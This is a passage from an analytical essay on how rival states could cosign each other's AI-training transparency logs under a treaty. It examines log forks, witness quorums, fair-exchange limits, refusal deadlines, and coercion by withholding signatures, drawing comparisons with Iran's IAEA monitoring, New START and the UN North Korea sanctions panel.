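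When a state changes alliance, relying parties also have to decide how to treat its older signatures. *Google Chrome's Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* covers a similar case, where one company takes over a log from another. Chrome attributes each signed receipt to whoever operated the log on the date of the receipt, so the takeover doesn't invalidate existing certificates. If N joined A's alliance in June, relying parties could likewise keep counting its January signatures as those of an unaligned state.

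That is safe only for signatures that other states already had on file in June. N still has its key, so it could backdate a new signature for A to January and claim it was unaligned then. The treaty could require witnesses to exchange copies of their cosignatures every month, so that relying parties could reject any old signature that turned up late. Relying parties would still have to guess how long before the announcement N began siding with A.

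### A fork with no dishonest witness

If the blocs don't trust each other's witnesses, each may prefer to rely on its own. Suppose B and its allies accept any checkpoint signed by two of B, B1 and B2, while N and M accept any checkpoint that both of them have signed. A sends R6 to B, B1 and B2, and R6\* to N and M. Each of the five witnesses checks the consistency proof and signs once. Every relying party then has the signatures it requires, and A has forked its log without any witness colluding.

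Niels Möller raised this possibility in the Sigsum discussion on what a cosignature means. He considered it a somewhat pathological case for people who verify software, since they can easily agree on a few witnesses. However, it might well be the default for hostile governments.

Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, give a condition for systems in which each party chooses whom to trust. Any quorum that one party accepts must share witnesses with any quorum that another accepts, and those shared witnesses must not all belong to a single group that both parties think might fail together. Two blocs that trust only their own members don't meet this condition, because their quorums have no witness in common.

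A partial overlap may not be enough either. Suppose two countries each have a list of seven trusted witnesses and accept signatures from any five, and *s* witnesses are on both lists. Each quorum of five leaves out two witnesses, so one quorum from each country can together leave out at most four of the shared witnesses and must have at least *s* − 4 in common.

| Witnesses on both lists (*s*) | Sure to be in both quorums | Double-signers tolerated |
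|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | None, and a fork needs no dishonest witness |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |

To tolerate two double-signers, the countries need identical lists.

The payment network Ripple offers a similar lesson. Each of its validators, the servers that approve payments, has a list of others it trusts not to collude. According to Cachin and Tackmann, early publications recommended an overlap of at least 20% between lists. A later analysis raised this to more than 40%, and another to at least 90%, assuming that fewer than a fifth of the servers on each list are faulty. Even then, the network could get stuck unless all the lists were the same. Ripple's validators have to agree on new payments, which is harder than cosigning a log, so these percentages don't apply to cosigning.

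Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, describe the underlying difficulty as a Catch-22 in which parties must agree on compatible trust assumptions before they have a trusted way to reach agreement. Ripple and Stellar, a similar network, handle this through published lists that everyone is encouraged to adopt, so in practice they resemble a system with one central list.

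Senn and Cachin describe each participant by a fixed set of attributes, such as location and operating system, and let each party choose the attribute it considers the best predictor of failure. One party might worry most about a flaw in an operating system, another about pressure from a government. Their construction guarantees that these choices are compatible. However, it needs exactly one participant for every combination of attribute values, and it is useful only if each attribute has at least four values. With alliance and software as the attributes, that means 16 witnesses, and each alliance would have to use four different kinds of software. Seven states can't meet these requirements, so they will probably have to negotiate a single list and let each country add its own demands.

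A could still be caught if the blocs never agreed on a list. Niels Möller suggested that a log should have to commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking. A would then have to guess whether to send R6 or R6\*. If both sides of the fork asked equally often, A would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right ten times in a row, and one wrong guess would give some witness both checkpoints. The seven witnesses could share a password, so A would know the caller was one of them but not which. They would also need to hide their network addresses and avoid asking at predictable times.

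Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, offer a remedy that doesn't depend on anonymity. They designed a log for software updates whose operator submits the root of the tree to a second, separately managed log. Under a treaty, B could record every checkpoint it receives from A in its own log. N witnesses B's log but normally sees only hashes, so it would ask B to reveal the entry for A's checkpoint at size 6 and prove that the entry is in the tree. N would find R6 there, with A's signature, where its own records have R6\*. N could recognise the fork without trusting B, and B could reveal that entry without disclosing anything about its own research.

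## Establishing who is responsible for a missing signature

A log can tolerate a missing signature even if no one knows why it is missing. Once too many are missing, the treaty's members will want to know who is to blame. State A may say that it sent state B a valid checkpoint and B refused to sign, while B says that nothing arrived or that the consistency proof was wrong.

In *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call this a he-said-she-said situation. Either A never sent the message, B received it but denies receiving it, or the network lost it. In all three cases, N sees a checkpoint without B's signature.

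The existing protocol can't show who is responsible, because B signs only when it accepts a checkpoint. Its refusals are unsigned error codes, which A could have fabricated. A recording of the encrypted connection doesn't prove that B sent them either, since both ends hold the keys that protect the messages. The codes are also ambiguous. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, B returns code 409 both when A makes a routine mistake about the size B last signed and when A presents a second root for a size B has already signed, which is a fork.

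N can at least check the claim about the proof. A's signature covers the checkpoint but not the hashes sent with it, so B could alter h45 and present the altered proof as A's. But A can give N the proof directly at any time. If it connects R6 to the R4 that B has cosigned, N only has to establish whether B received it in time.

### Who signs first

B similarly worries that it might sign promptly, only for A to discard the cosignature and report a refusal. B therefore wants a signed receipt before it hands over the cosignature, while A wants the cosignature before it signs a receipt. Computer scientists call this problem fair exchange. A procedure is fair if either both sides get what they wanted or neither does.

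Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee this by themselves. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, give the argument, which goes like this for A and B:

1. Suppose that some procedure is always fair. It has to end, so there is a message from B that first gives A everything it needs.
2. B will only send that message if it already has A's receipt. Otherwise, A could take the cosignature and stop.
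3. But then there was an earlier moment when B had the receipt and A did not have the cosignature. B could have stopped there, so the procedure wasn't fair.

Guaranteed delivery times would not solve this. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that, even when messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange is impossible without an identified participant that everyone trusts in advance.

B could solve part of the problem by publishing its cosignature, so that A can't deny it exists. But B writes the date on it, so a cosignature dated Monday and published on Tuesday doesn't prove that B sent it on Monday. Pagnia and colleagues point out that only the receiver knows when an item arrived, and that even a trusted third party can't settle a dispute about lateness. They leave time-sensitive items out of the rest of their survey, so it doesn't cover a cosignature with a deadline.

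### Third parties that step in only when needed

"Optimistic" protocols use a third party only if something goes wrong. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) outlines the best-known design, by Asokan and colleagues. Alice sends Bob her signature in encrypted form. Bob can check that it is the right signature, but only the third party can decrypt it. Bob then sends his own signature, and Alice replies with hers, unencrypted. If she doesn't, Bob takes his signature to the third party, which decrypts Alice's. If Bob never replies, Alice can ask the third party to cancel, and it will then refuse to decrypt her signature.

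This works well for two people who both want a contract. It helps A much less, because an exchange still counts as fair if neither side gets anything, so B can decline to start. B also can't deposit an encrypted cosignature in advance, because it doesn't yet know what A's next checkpoint will be.

The third party also needs authority. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) assumes that the third party has enough leverage over both sides to make them complete the exchange. Pagnia and colleagues mention a bailiff, who can collect a debt without the debtor's cooperation. A bailiff could not obtain B's signature this way, because the signing key is in a vault in B's capital.

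Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that a party that holds off from calling the third party gives its opponent control over the outcome. This holds for any optimistic protocol that is fair and lets each side end the exchange without waiting indefinitely. In their example, a stockbroker has a buyer's signed commitment and looks for cheaper shares while the buyer waits for an answer. If she finds none, she cancels the deal by telling the third party that the buyer never replied. Likewise, if A waits 24 hours before complaining, B has 24 hours to see how other negotiations go before deciding whether to sign.

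A doesn't have to wait, though, and can send every checkpoint through third parties from the start. Designers prefer optimistic protocols because a third party that handles every transaction is slow and expensive, but A's daily message is under five kilobytes, including one quantum-resistant signature and a full-length proof.

### Relays and public notice

Suppose A sends each checkpoint to several unaligned relays as well as to B. Each relay signs a receipt, forwards the checkpoint to B, and reports what came back. B's server needs no changes, because it already accepts A's signed checkpoints from anyone. If B replies to the relays as well as to A, A can't suppress the cosignature.

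The number of relays depends on how many may lie. Suppose that up to *d* of *r* relays are dishonest, and that the treaty requires *q* matching reports. The dishonest ones can't invent a refusal by themselves if *q* is at least *d* + 1. They can't suppress a true report if the honest relays are numerous enough, so *r* − *d* must be at least *q*. Together these give

*r* ≥ 2*d* + 1

To allow for one dishonest relay, the treaty needs three relays and two matching reports. The treaty's secretariat could join N and M as the third relay.

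The relays' reports show that B did not answer them, but they can't show why. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), which describes a system for finding faulty computers in a network whose owners distrust each other, calls a computer "exposed" if there is proof that it broke the rules and "suspected" if it has failed to acknowledge a message. A suspected computer can clear itself at any time by acknowledging the message, and the others can refuse to deal with it until it does. A treaty could copy this by having the relays report "no answer from B" and withdraw the report once B signed. But B could then sign every checkpoint a day late and never be more than suspected.

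The treaty could instead count a checkpoint as delivered once A posts it on a noticeboard that all members read. B could no longer claim that nothing arrived, but the members might disagree about when A posted it. For example, A could announce on Monday that B had ignored a checkpoint and post the checkpoint only afterwards, and anyone who looked after that would find it there.

Blockchain engineers face the same problem. *Primer on data availability checks* (Feist, 2019) explains that if data appear after somebody has reported them missing, nobody can tell whether the producer published them late or the report was false, so it is impossible to punish either side. Feist's solution is for every user to check that the data are available by downloading random pieces. A checkpoint is small enough for every member to download all of it, even every hour.

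N could also establish the time of each notice by recording it in its own log. If B cosigns N's three o'clock checkpoint, and N can prove that the checkpoint includes A's notice, B can't later claim that A posted the notice at midnight. This method is inferred from the second-log idea in the previous section. It doesn't prove that B read the notice, and it fails if B has also stopped signing N's log.

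### Refusals that B would have to sign

A better protocol would have B sign its refusals. Each one would identify the checkpoint, include a hash of the proof B received, and give the date and a reason. Other states could check most of the reasons:

| B's reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A used the wrong old size | B's latest cosignature, which shows the right one |
| The proof fails | Recomputing it from the two roots |
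| The root conflicts with one B has signed | The other checkpoint, with A's signature |
| B doesn't recognise A's key | The treaty's list of keys |
| B's server has a fault | Nothing conclusive |
| B's government has decided not to sign | B's own admission |

A false reason would now leave evidence against B. If B signed the statement "the proof fails" and attached a hash of the valid proof, N could show that B was lying.

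B would therefore be foolish to sign a false refusal when it could stay silent. The same difficulty came up in *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, a discussion among developers of the Ethereum blockchain. They worried that some participants might ignore other people's messages and then pretend not to have received them. One suggestion was to ask participants for a signed promise to include each message. Dishonest participants would have to leave the request unanswered, which would look suspicious but wouldn't prove dishonesty.

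### Deadlines and outages

If B hasn't responded by a set deadline, its silence counts as a refusal. Nobody then has to decide whether B is slow or has stopped responding, which Pagnia and colleagues say A can't know at any given moment. However, some innocent failures will also count as refusals.

Log software is designed to wait only briefly for witnesses. The default timeout in *append_lifecycle.go* is five seconds. Even a 24-hour deadline may be too short for a treaty. Slides from Transparency.dev on the failures of public logs list multi-day outages in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and a 2023 outage that affected three logs for several weeks. Witnesses store much less data than logs do and should be easier to repair, but a state might also want time to investigate a suspected break-in before turning its server back on.

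The treaty could instead allow each witness to miss a fixed share of checkpoints. Apple requires the certificate logs it accepts to be available 99% of the time, and measures their availability itself. The same standard would let a witness that signs once a day miss three checkpoints a year, but B could choose to miss them on the three days when A most needed its signature.

States would want a neutral party to monitor whether each witness is working. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* describes a service that repeatedly sends a witness the same small test checkpoint and checks that it returns a fresh signature. Geomys recommends testing from several locations and raising an alarm only if all of them get errors for more than 15 minutes. B could not plausibly blame a power cut if its server signed the secretariat's test checkpoint at ten o'clock but left A's checkpoint unsigned.

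B could still switch the whole server off. If that server also witnesses the logs of N, M and B's own allies, B would have to hold up all of them to hurt A, and everyone would notice. The treaty should therefore require each state to use one server for all the logs it witnesses, although a real fault would then affect all of them.

### Substitute witnesses

If B misses the deadline, another witness could sign in its place. Pagnia and colleagues describe a version of this for contracts, in which a trusted third party may replace a missing signature and everyone agrees in advance to treat the replacement as equally valid.

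B's cosignature is useful because only B knows what B has seen, whereas a contract means the same thing whoever certifies it. The substitute would have to check with B before signing, as would N and M under the earlier rule that let them sign in B's place. Otherwise, A could use the substitute to fork the log. The substitute would also need to have followed A's log from the beginning, because otherwise its first signature would prove almost nothing.

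Choosing the substitute is just as hard. B1 would probably refuse to sign whenever B refused. N might sign, but A would then have an incentive to knock B's server offline whenever A preferred N's signature to B's.

### Three rules for an unsigned checkpoint

Since the evidence will often be inconclusive, the treaty needs a rule for checkpoints that still lack signatures at the deadline. One option is to penalise A and B equally. According to the Ethereum discussion, this gives both sides a strong incentive to behave, as long as nobody can leave. If they can, an attacker may accept small losses to impose similar ones on others until they give up. N and M gain little from being witnesses, so they would probably leave first. Another option is to penalise only the silent party, but then someone can pretend to be ignored. One of the developers raised this problem and said they had no answer.

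Three rules remain, all of which deal with A's checkpoint first and B's conduct later. The first treats the missing signature as a breach by A, the second stops A's permitted work until the signature arrives, and the third lets the checkpoint stand provisionally on the signatures it has. To compare them, suppose relying parties require five of seven signatures, the deadline is 24 hours, and provisional standing lasts up to seven days.

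- Monday, 12:00: A sends R6 and h45 to all seven witnesses and to the three relays.
- 12:05: A1, A2, N and M have signed. B, B1 and B2 have not, so A is one signature short.
- 12:10: The relays forward the checkpoint to B and its allies, get no answer, and report this.
- 18:00: B's government tells reporters that A's proof was invalid. N and M check h45 again and find nothing wrong.
- 22:00: B's server signs the secretariat's test checkpoint, but still not A's.
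- Tuesday, 12:00: The deadline passes.
- 15:00: B publishes a cosignature on R6, dated Monday at 12:02, and says that A must have lost it.

The timestamp on B's cosignature is almost certainly false. If B had signed at 12:02, its server would have had size 6 on record by 12:10 and would have reported that size to the relays. B could reply that its connections to all three relays had failed.

| Rule | Tuesday, 12:00 | Tuesday, 15:00 |
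|---|---|---|
| Counts against A | A is in breach | A has five signatures, but the breach stays on record unless A wins an appeal |
| Stops A's work | A halts its approved training runs | A may restart them |
| Stands provisionally | A carries on, with four signatures | A has five signatures and the matter is closed |

If the missing signature counts against A, B can put A in breach by doing nothing, and any member that wants to leave the treaty or keep its sanctions gains an excuse. The rule's main attraction is that it gives A no such excuse, so A has no reason to invent a refusal and a strong reason to deliver its checkpoints early and by several routes. In this case, however, A delivered them that way and was still in breach at noon.

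If A's work stops whenever B's signature is late, nobody has to assign blame, but A loses computing time immediately. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the three hours between the deadline and B's signature amount to 300,000 lost chip-hours. Website certificates already work under a similar rule. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* calls it a bottleneck, because the companies that issue certificates must first obtain signatures from several logs. Those companies can try another log if one is down, but A can't replace B's bloc. The rule also lets anyone who can disable the servers of B and its allies stop A's work, including hackers with no stake in the treaty. B can blame its silence on a fault, and A could keep its chips running and say that no state would let a rival's broken server shut down its laboratories.

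Provisional standing takes away B's power to cause sudden harm but gives some of that power to A. In the fork that failed earlier, A1 and A2 signed both sides, and R6\* was one signature short of five. With provisional standing and no relays, A could tell N that B had refused to sign, and N would accept R6\* for a week. With relays, N would forward R6\* to B, and B would answer with R6, which carries A's signature. A checkpoint should therefore stand provisionally only if the relays report that they tried to deliver that same checkpoint to B.

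With that condition, this rule looks like the best of the three, because a later cosignature can easily make up for a missing one. If B signs a later checkpoint at size 20, it also vouches for entries 4 and 5. Until then, A could rewrite those entries without contradicting anything B has signed, but N and M have signed them and would object.

The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft for logs of the encryption keys used in messaging, also lets users rely on entries that an outside auditor hasn't yet covered, up to a maximum lag. Cautious applications can wait until that lag has passed. N could likewise accept a provisional checkpoint as a record of routine work but wait for B's signature before approving a larger training run.

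If B is still silent after seven days, the members must either apply one of the harsher rules or let A continue without B. By then they would have a week of relay reports and test results to judge by, and few ordinary faults last that long.

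## Refusing to sign as a means of coercion

Suppose the seven days of provisional standing run out and nobody still doubts that B is refusing on purpose. B's foreign minister then says B will sign A's checkpoints again once A lifts its ban on exporting advanced chips. Whether this demand is wise depends mostly on what A can do in return.

A can respond by refusing to sign B's checkpoints, because B also has AI laboratories and keeps its own log under the agreement, with A as one of the witnesses. When relying parties require five of seven signatures, each side needs two allies to refuse with it to block a checkpoint, but for now it is simpler to treat each bloc as a single player.

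### When refusing pays

Rival states that cosign each other's logs are in what economists call a repeated game. Each state repeatedly chooses whether to sign, so either can punish the other later for what it does today.

We can divide the treaty's life into periods of, say, three months. B refuses once and gains *g*. Starting in the next period, A refuses to sign B's log for *T* periods, and B loses *L* in each of them. Later losses count for less, so B multiplies each loss by *d*, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period before it occurs. A low *d* can mean that B's government is impatient or that it doubts the treaty will last.

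Adding up the losses, A's retaliation deters B if

*g* < *dL*(1 − *d*^*T*) / (1 − *d*)

If *g* = 5, *L* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, B loses 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5 over three periods of retaliation, or 4.9 in total, so it still comes out slightly ahead. A fourth period raises the total loss to 6.2, and B would have done better to sign.

The length of retaliation that A needs rises steeply as *L* falls:

| Cost to B of each period without A's signature (*L*) | Periods of retaliation needed |
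|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 25 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |

In the last row, B loses only 4.5 even from permanent retaliation. A state that runs little AI research is in this position because a stalled log hardly affects it, whereas the state with the largest laboratories has the most to lose from a refusal. B1 and B2 may have no laboratories, in which case A can't punish them through the log for joining B's boycott.

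Impatience has a similar effect. If B's government faces an election and *d* is 0.7, it loses only 4.7 from permanent retaliation, even when *L* is 2.

A has some influence over *g*, because B's gain depends on whether A gives in. If an end to the export ban is worth 20 to B, and B thinks it has a one in four chance of getting it, then *g* is 5. If refusing would bring four periods of retaliation, B needs at least a 31% chance of success to make refusing worthwhile. A therefore benefits from a reputation for never giving in. If it gives in once, B and every other witness will rate their chances higher next time.

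A also loses something by retaliating. If A stops signing B's checkpoints, B has little reason to keep sending them, since it gets nothing in return, or to open its records when A challenges them. Each side would then know less about the other's research just as relations were getting worse. In principle, A could keep checking B's checkpoints without signing them if B still sent them, and only the other members would lose A's assurance that B has a single history.

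If A loses 1.5 in each period of this, it loses 5.2 over four periods, discounted to the day it starts. A will accept that loss only if it expects to prevent refusals that would harm it more. If B guesses that A will give up after two periods, B expects to lose only 3.4 and refuses anyway.

The numbers are invented, and governments don't calculate this way. But states have withheld cooperation with nuclear monitoring several times to get something else they wanted, so we can compare the model with some history. These cases are a biased sample, because governments that considered refusing and decided against it don't make the news.

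### Iran and the camera footage

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extra monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran's parliament responded in December 2020 with a law that would suspend the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came first, according to USIP, a research institute in Washington.

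Two days before that part of the law took effect in February 2021, Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise. The cameras would keep running at declared sites, but Iran would hold the footage for three months without showing it to anyone. Iran would hand the footage over if the United States lifted sanctions. Otherwise, Iran's atomic energy organisation said, it would delete the recordings.

The three months ended in May, and Iran extended the arrangement by one month. When that month ended on 24 June, Iran neither renewed the arrangement nor deleted the footage. AFP's *Iran says 'no decision' taken to erase nuclear site tapes* (2021) reports a foreign ministry spokesman saying there had been no decision either way. An American official had already warned that a blind period would make the nuclear deal much harder to restore (Masterson, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran on Past Nuclear Activities*, 2021),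 so Iran's threat also endangered a deal that Iran wanted back.

By September the inspectors urgently needed to change the cameras' memory cards, and the IAEA's board was about to censure Iran. Iran let the inspectors in under an agreement struck the day before the board met, and the board did not censure it (Davenport, *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*, 2021). Iran still kept them out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj where an attack had damaged the cameras. In December it agreed to new cameras there, but an Iranian official said the inspectors would see no images until sanctions ended (AFP, *Iran says UN can't see nuclear images until sanctions end*, 2021).

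The arrangement broke down in June 2022. Gambrell's *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (2022) reports that the board censured Iran over nuclear material at three undeclared sites, and that Iran began removing 27 cameras. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the agency could still use the stored data if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. The cameras were not back in that time, and three years later IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore that knowledge.

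Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still had no access to those sites in November 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran has told the IAEA it can't discuss monitoring while under military threat.

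Iran delayed a censure by nine months but didn't get the sanctions relief it had demanded. In the model's terms, the prize was very large and the penalty small, so Iran had little reason to be deterred. Davenport notes that a censure would have had little practical effect in the near term, although it could have brought the matter to the Security Council.

The Iranian law also helped make the threat believable by setting criminal penalties for officials who failed to carry it out. B's parliament could pass a similar law forbidding B's technicians to sign until the export ban ends. A would take the refusal more seriously, but B's diplomats would find it harder to accept half of what they had asked for. When Iran's government made its compromise in February, parliament voted 221 to 6 to review a report alleging that the government had broken the law.

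Iran, like A, was a host withholding records of its own activity. This cast suspicion on Iran itself, whereas B's refusal to sign casts suspicion on A. The closest equivalent in an AI agreement would be for A to keep publishing checkpoints while refusing to open any record that B challenged.

The damage Iran threatened was also harder to undo. Work in a centrifuge workshop can't be filmed after the fact, but if A has kept its records, B can make up for months of missing signatures by signing one later checkpoint. Because its refusal is easier to reverse, B has less leverage than Iran had and can refuse more casually.

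### New START and retaliation in kind

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles, and inspected each other's bases. They stopped the inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic.

*Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) describes how Russia then gradually withdrew its cooperation. Russia barred inspections in August 2022, called off a November meeting of the treaty's commission the day before it was due, and suspended its participation in February 2023. President Putin said Russia would resume participation only after the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) also describes an attempt to use the treaty as leverage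 over American aid.

The American response is the closest thing to a real test of A's retaliation. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States withheld its half-yearly data in March, after confirming that Russia would not send its own. In June it also stopped sending notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld flight data from missile tests. It told Russia in advance, called the measures proportionate, and promised to reverse them if Russia complied.

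Russia did not comply. In talks the week before the United States announced the June measures, it "refused to change" course, an American official said in Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) records that Russia provided no inspections, data or notifications throughout 2024. The department was confident that Russia had not gone far over the warhead limit, but thought it might have been over by a small number for part of the year. Russia no longer received American notifications either, so each side knew less about the other.

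This is a worse result for A than the model predicts, because the two arsenals were of similar size and Russia should have had a good deal to lose. There are two likely explanations. The United States had published its main totals in May, so Russia still had some of the information being withheld. More importantly, the Kremlin was trying to influence a war, which mattered more to it than anything the United States could withhold under the treaty. If B refuses to sign over something that important, A won't change B's mind by withholding its own signature from B's log.

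New START expired in February 2026 with no successor (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The governments are at least in contact. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

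Both countries withheld their own records, so both acted as hosts. Russia had also stopped acting as an inspector. The State Department notes that Russia had not announced an inspection in the United States since February 2020. This was the closest Russia came to refusing as a witness, and it did the United States no harm, because American declarations counted even if Russia did not check them. A quorum rule that requires B's signature would let B keep the other state's logs from counting, a power that neither side had under New START.

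### Russia's veto of the North Korea panel

A veto in the UN Security Council is closer to what B would do. From 2009, a panel of eight experts investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate regularly, and did so unanimously for 14 years. In March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia's vote against was enough to end it (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*).

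Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. South Korea's delegate said a permanent member had taken the panel hostage. The American delegate said Russia had instead acted because the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations. Russia's delegate, who had complained before the vote that the panel printed biased information, replied that Western states wanted to use it for "unfounded insinuations" against Russia.

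If Russia mainly wanted to change the sanctions, some concession would have persuaded it to let the panel continue, but no concession would have worked if it mainly wanted to stop the reports. A would face the same uncertainty about B's motives, and could give up its export ban only to find that B had another reason not to sign.

The sanctions stayed in force, and *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the United States immediately began looking for another way to monitor them. That October, eleven states announced a new monitoring team in the *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (UK government). According to a joint statement by the MSMT, its first report dealt mainly with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, so the veto did not keep that subject out of the news, if Russia had hoped it would.

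The MSMT is still working, and before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings about North Korean workers on their territory. But its members are the United States and ten friendly countries, and it relies on information from their governments and on open sources. North Korea dismissed it as an American-backed "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's claim that North Korea's banned coal exports have recovered in the absence of UN oversight. It is hard to know how much of that trade the UN panel would have prevented, because North Korea also evaded sanctions while the panel existed.

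A could likewise carry on without B's bloc, and would be better off than the MSMT if N and M kept signing. If only A1 and A2 still signed, only A's friends would be vouching for its log, which is the problem B's signature was meant to solve.

The panel was also easier for Russia to end because its mandate expired unless the Council renewed it. Russia only had to block one resolution. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member. A cosigning agreement involves the same choice, since it can either lapse or continue by default when a state leaves a checkpoint unsigned.

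### Making refusal less rewarding

The most direct remedy is a quorum that can be reached without any one bloc. This takes more unaligned witnesses than rivals, as calculated earlier. B could still embarrass A by refusing to sign, but A's log would continue. If this reduces *g* from 5 to 1, three periods of retaliation are enough to deter B even when *L* is only 0.5, where permanent retaliation failed before. However, everyone would depend more on the unaligned states, and A would have more reason to buy their support.

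Provisional acceptance also reduces *g*, because B can no longer put A in breach just before a summit by missing one signature. But if A is in breach once the seven days end, B can get the same result by withholding its signature for that long. The treaty could instead keep accepting the checkpoint after seven days, subject to the same relay reports as before, unless a member produces evidence against it, such as a conflicting checkpoint. B would then have to persuade other states to act, as Russia would have had to do if the panel's mandate had continued by default.

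Another approach is to keep signing separate from other disputes. Malta's delegate asked the Security Council to do this with the panel, and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to discuss arms limits with Russia regardless of what else was happening between them. Neither attempt worked. A clause that allows only technical reasons for refusing would probably do no better by itself, but if B refused for any other reason, it would clearly be in breach and A would have a legal basis for responding.

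Separate agreements may hold up better in a dispute than separate clauses. While the United States withheld its New START notifications, it continued to notify Russia of missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement required it. States could put cosigning in a short agreement of its own, so that a dispute over research limits wouldn't automatically stop the signatures. They could also have a technical agency run each witness server and let it sign automatically. A minister who wanted to refuse would then have to order the signing to stop, rather than just withhold approval.

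The treaty could also make retaliation automatic. If B missed its deadline without a good reason, A's server would stop signing B's checkpoints for a fixed time, so B could no longer hope that A would decide not to retaliate. One period of retaliation per refusal would not deter B, even though it seems fair, because with the original numbers B would lose only 1.8 and gain 5. Four periods would deter B but might look disproportionate, and the State Department took care to call its own measures proportionate because international law requires proportionality. States would therefore have to agree on a longer penalty in advance.

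The two states would also have to decide whether A's retaliation ends early if B gives in. The American measures were to end as soon as Russia complied, which gives a state a reason to come back but means that a short refusal brings only a short penalty. A penalty of fixed length would deter short refusals more but give a state less reason to come back early. Under either rule, a technical fault could set off repeated retaliation. If B's server breaks down for two weeks and A's stops signing in response, B's server might count that as a refusal and stop signing in turn, and the cycle could continue indefinitely. The treaty would have to state that authorised retaliation never justifies further retaliation.

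A could keep some of its view of B's log by continuing to sign B's checkpoints but depositing the signatures with the treaty's secretariat. B's log would stall until the dispute ended, when the secretariat would release the complete set of signatures. This resembles the sealed footage in Iran, except that a third party would hold the material instead of one of the disputing states. The arrangement works only if B keeps sending its checkpoints, so the treaty should require every host to send them even to a witness that has stopped signing.

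None of this lets A punish a state that has nothing to log. A would have to retaliate outside the agreement, with tariffs for example, and signing would again become part of a wider dispute.

### The case for giving B a veto

B might not join without a veto. The agreement asks B to limit its own research and to rely on a log kept by its rival. If the other members can accept that log over B's objections, B has to worry that A, its allies and a few neutral governments that need loans from A will approve whatever A wants. The United States and the Soviet Union both insisted on a veto when they negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, for much the same reason.

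The North Korea panel can also serve as evidence for this view. Russia ended it in 2024, but only after 14 years in which Russia and China had repeatedly voted to renew it. A body without a veto could have overruled Russia, but Russia might never have joined it. Russia cannot veto the MSMT's work, but neither Russia nor China has endorsed the MSMT.

A veto could also compensate B if B is behind in AI. B would then get little out of reciprocity, since it would have few training runs for others to hold up, and it might see the agreement as a way to keep it behind. A might accept a veto to get B to join. But A can't deter B from using the veto in this case, and A knows that before it signs the treaty. Giving B a veto could therefore lead A to stay out.

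B also needs a veto less than it may think. It can refuse to recognise any checkpoint it hasn't signed, and its own records will expose a fork whether or not others accept A's log. A veto only adds control over what N and M accept, which has some value if they are about to approve a dangerous training run but almost none during routine operation.

It would make sense to limit the veto accordingly. Routine checkpoints could be valid without B's signature, but B would still have to sign decisions that are hard to reverse, such as approving a run above the usual limit. Alternatively, B could be allowed to delay a checkpoint for seven days, up to three times a year, if it signs a statement of its reasons. That would give B time to investigate a suspicion and limit the delays to 21 days a year, although B could choose the 21 days that hurt A most. Either version would still give B some leverage,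 but much less than the power to stop A's log whenever it likes.

Under any quorum rule, B could still stop publishing checkpoints of its own log, as Iran and Russia withheld their own records, and demand a concession for resuming. But B would then have to explain a gap in its own log rather than in A's.

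## False and mistaken accusations of a forked log

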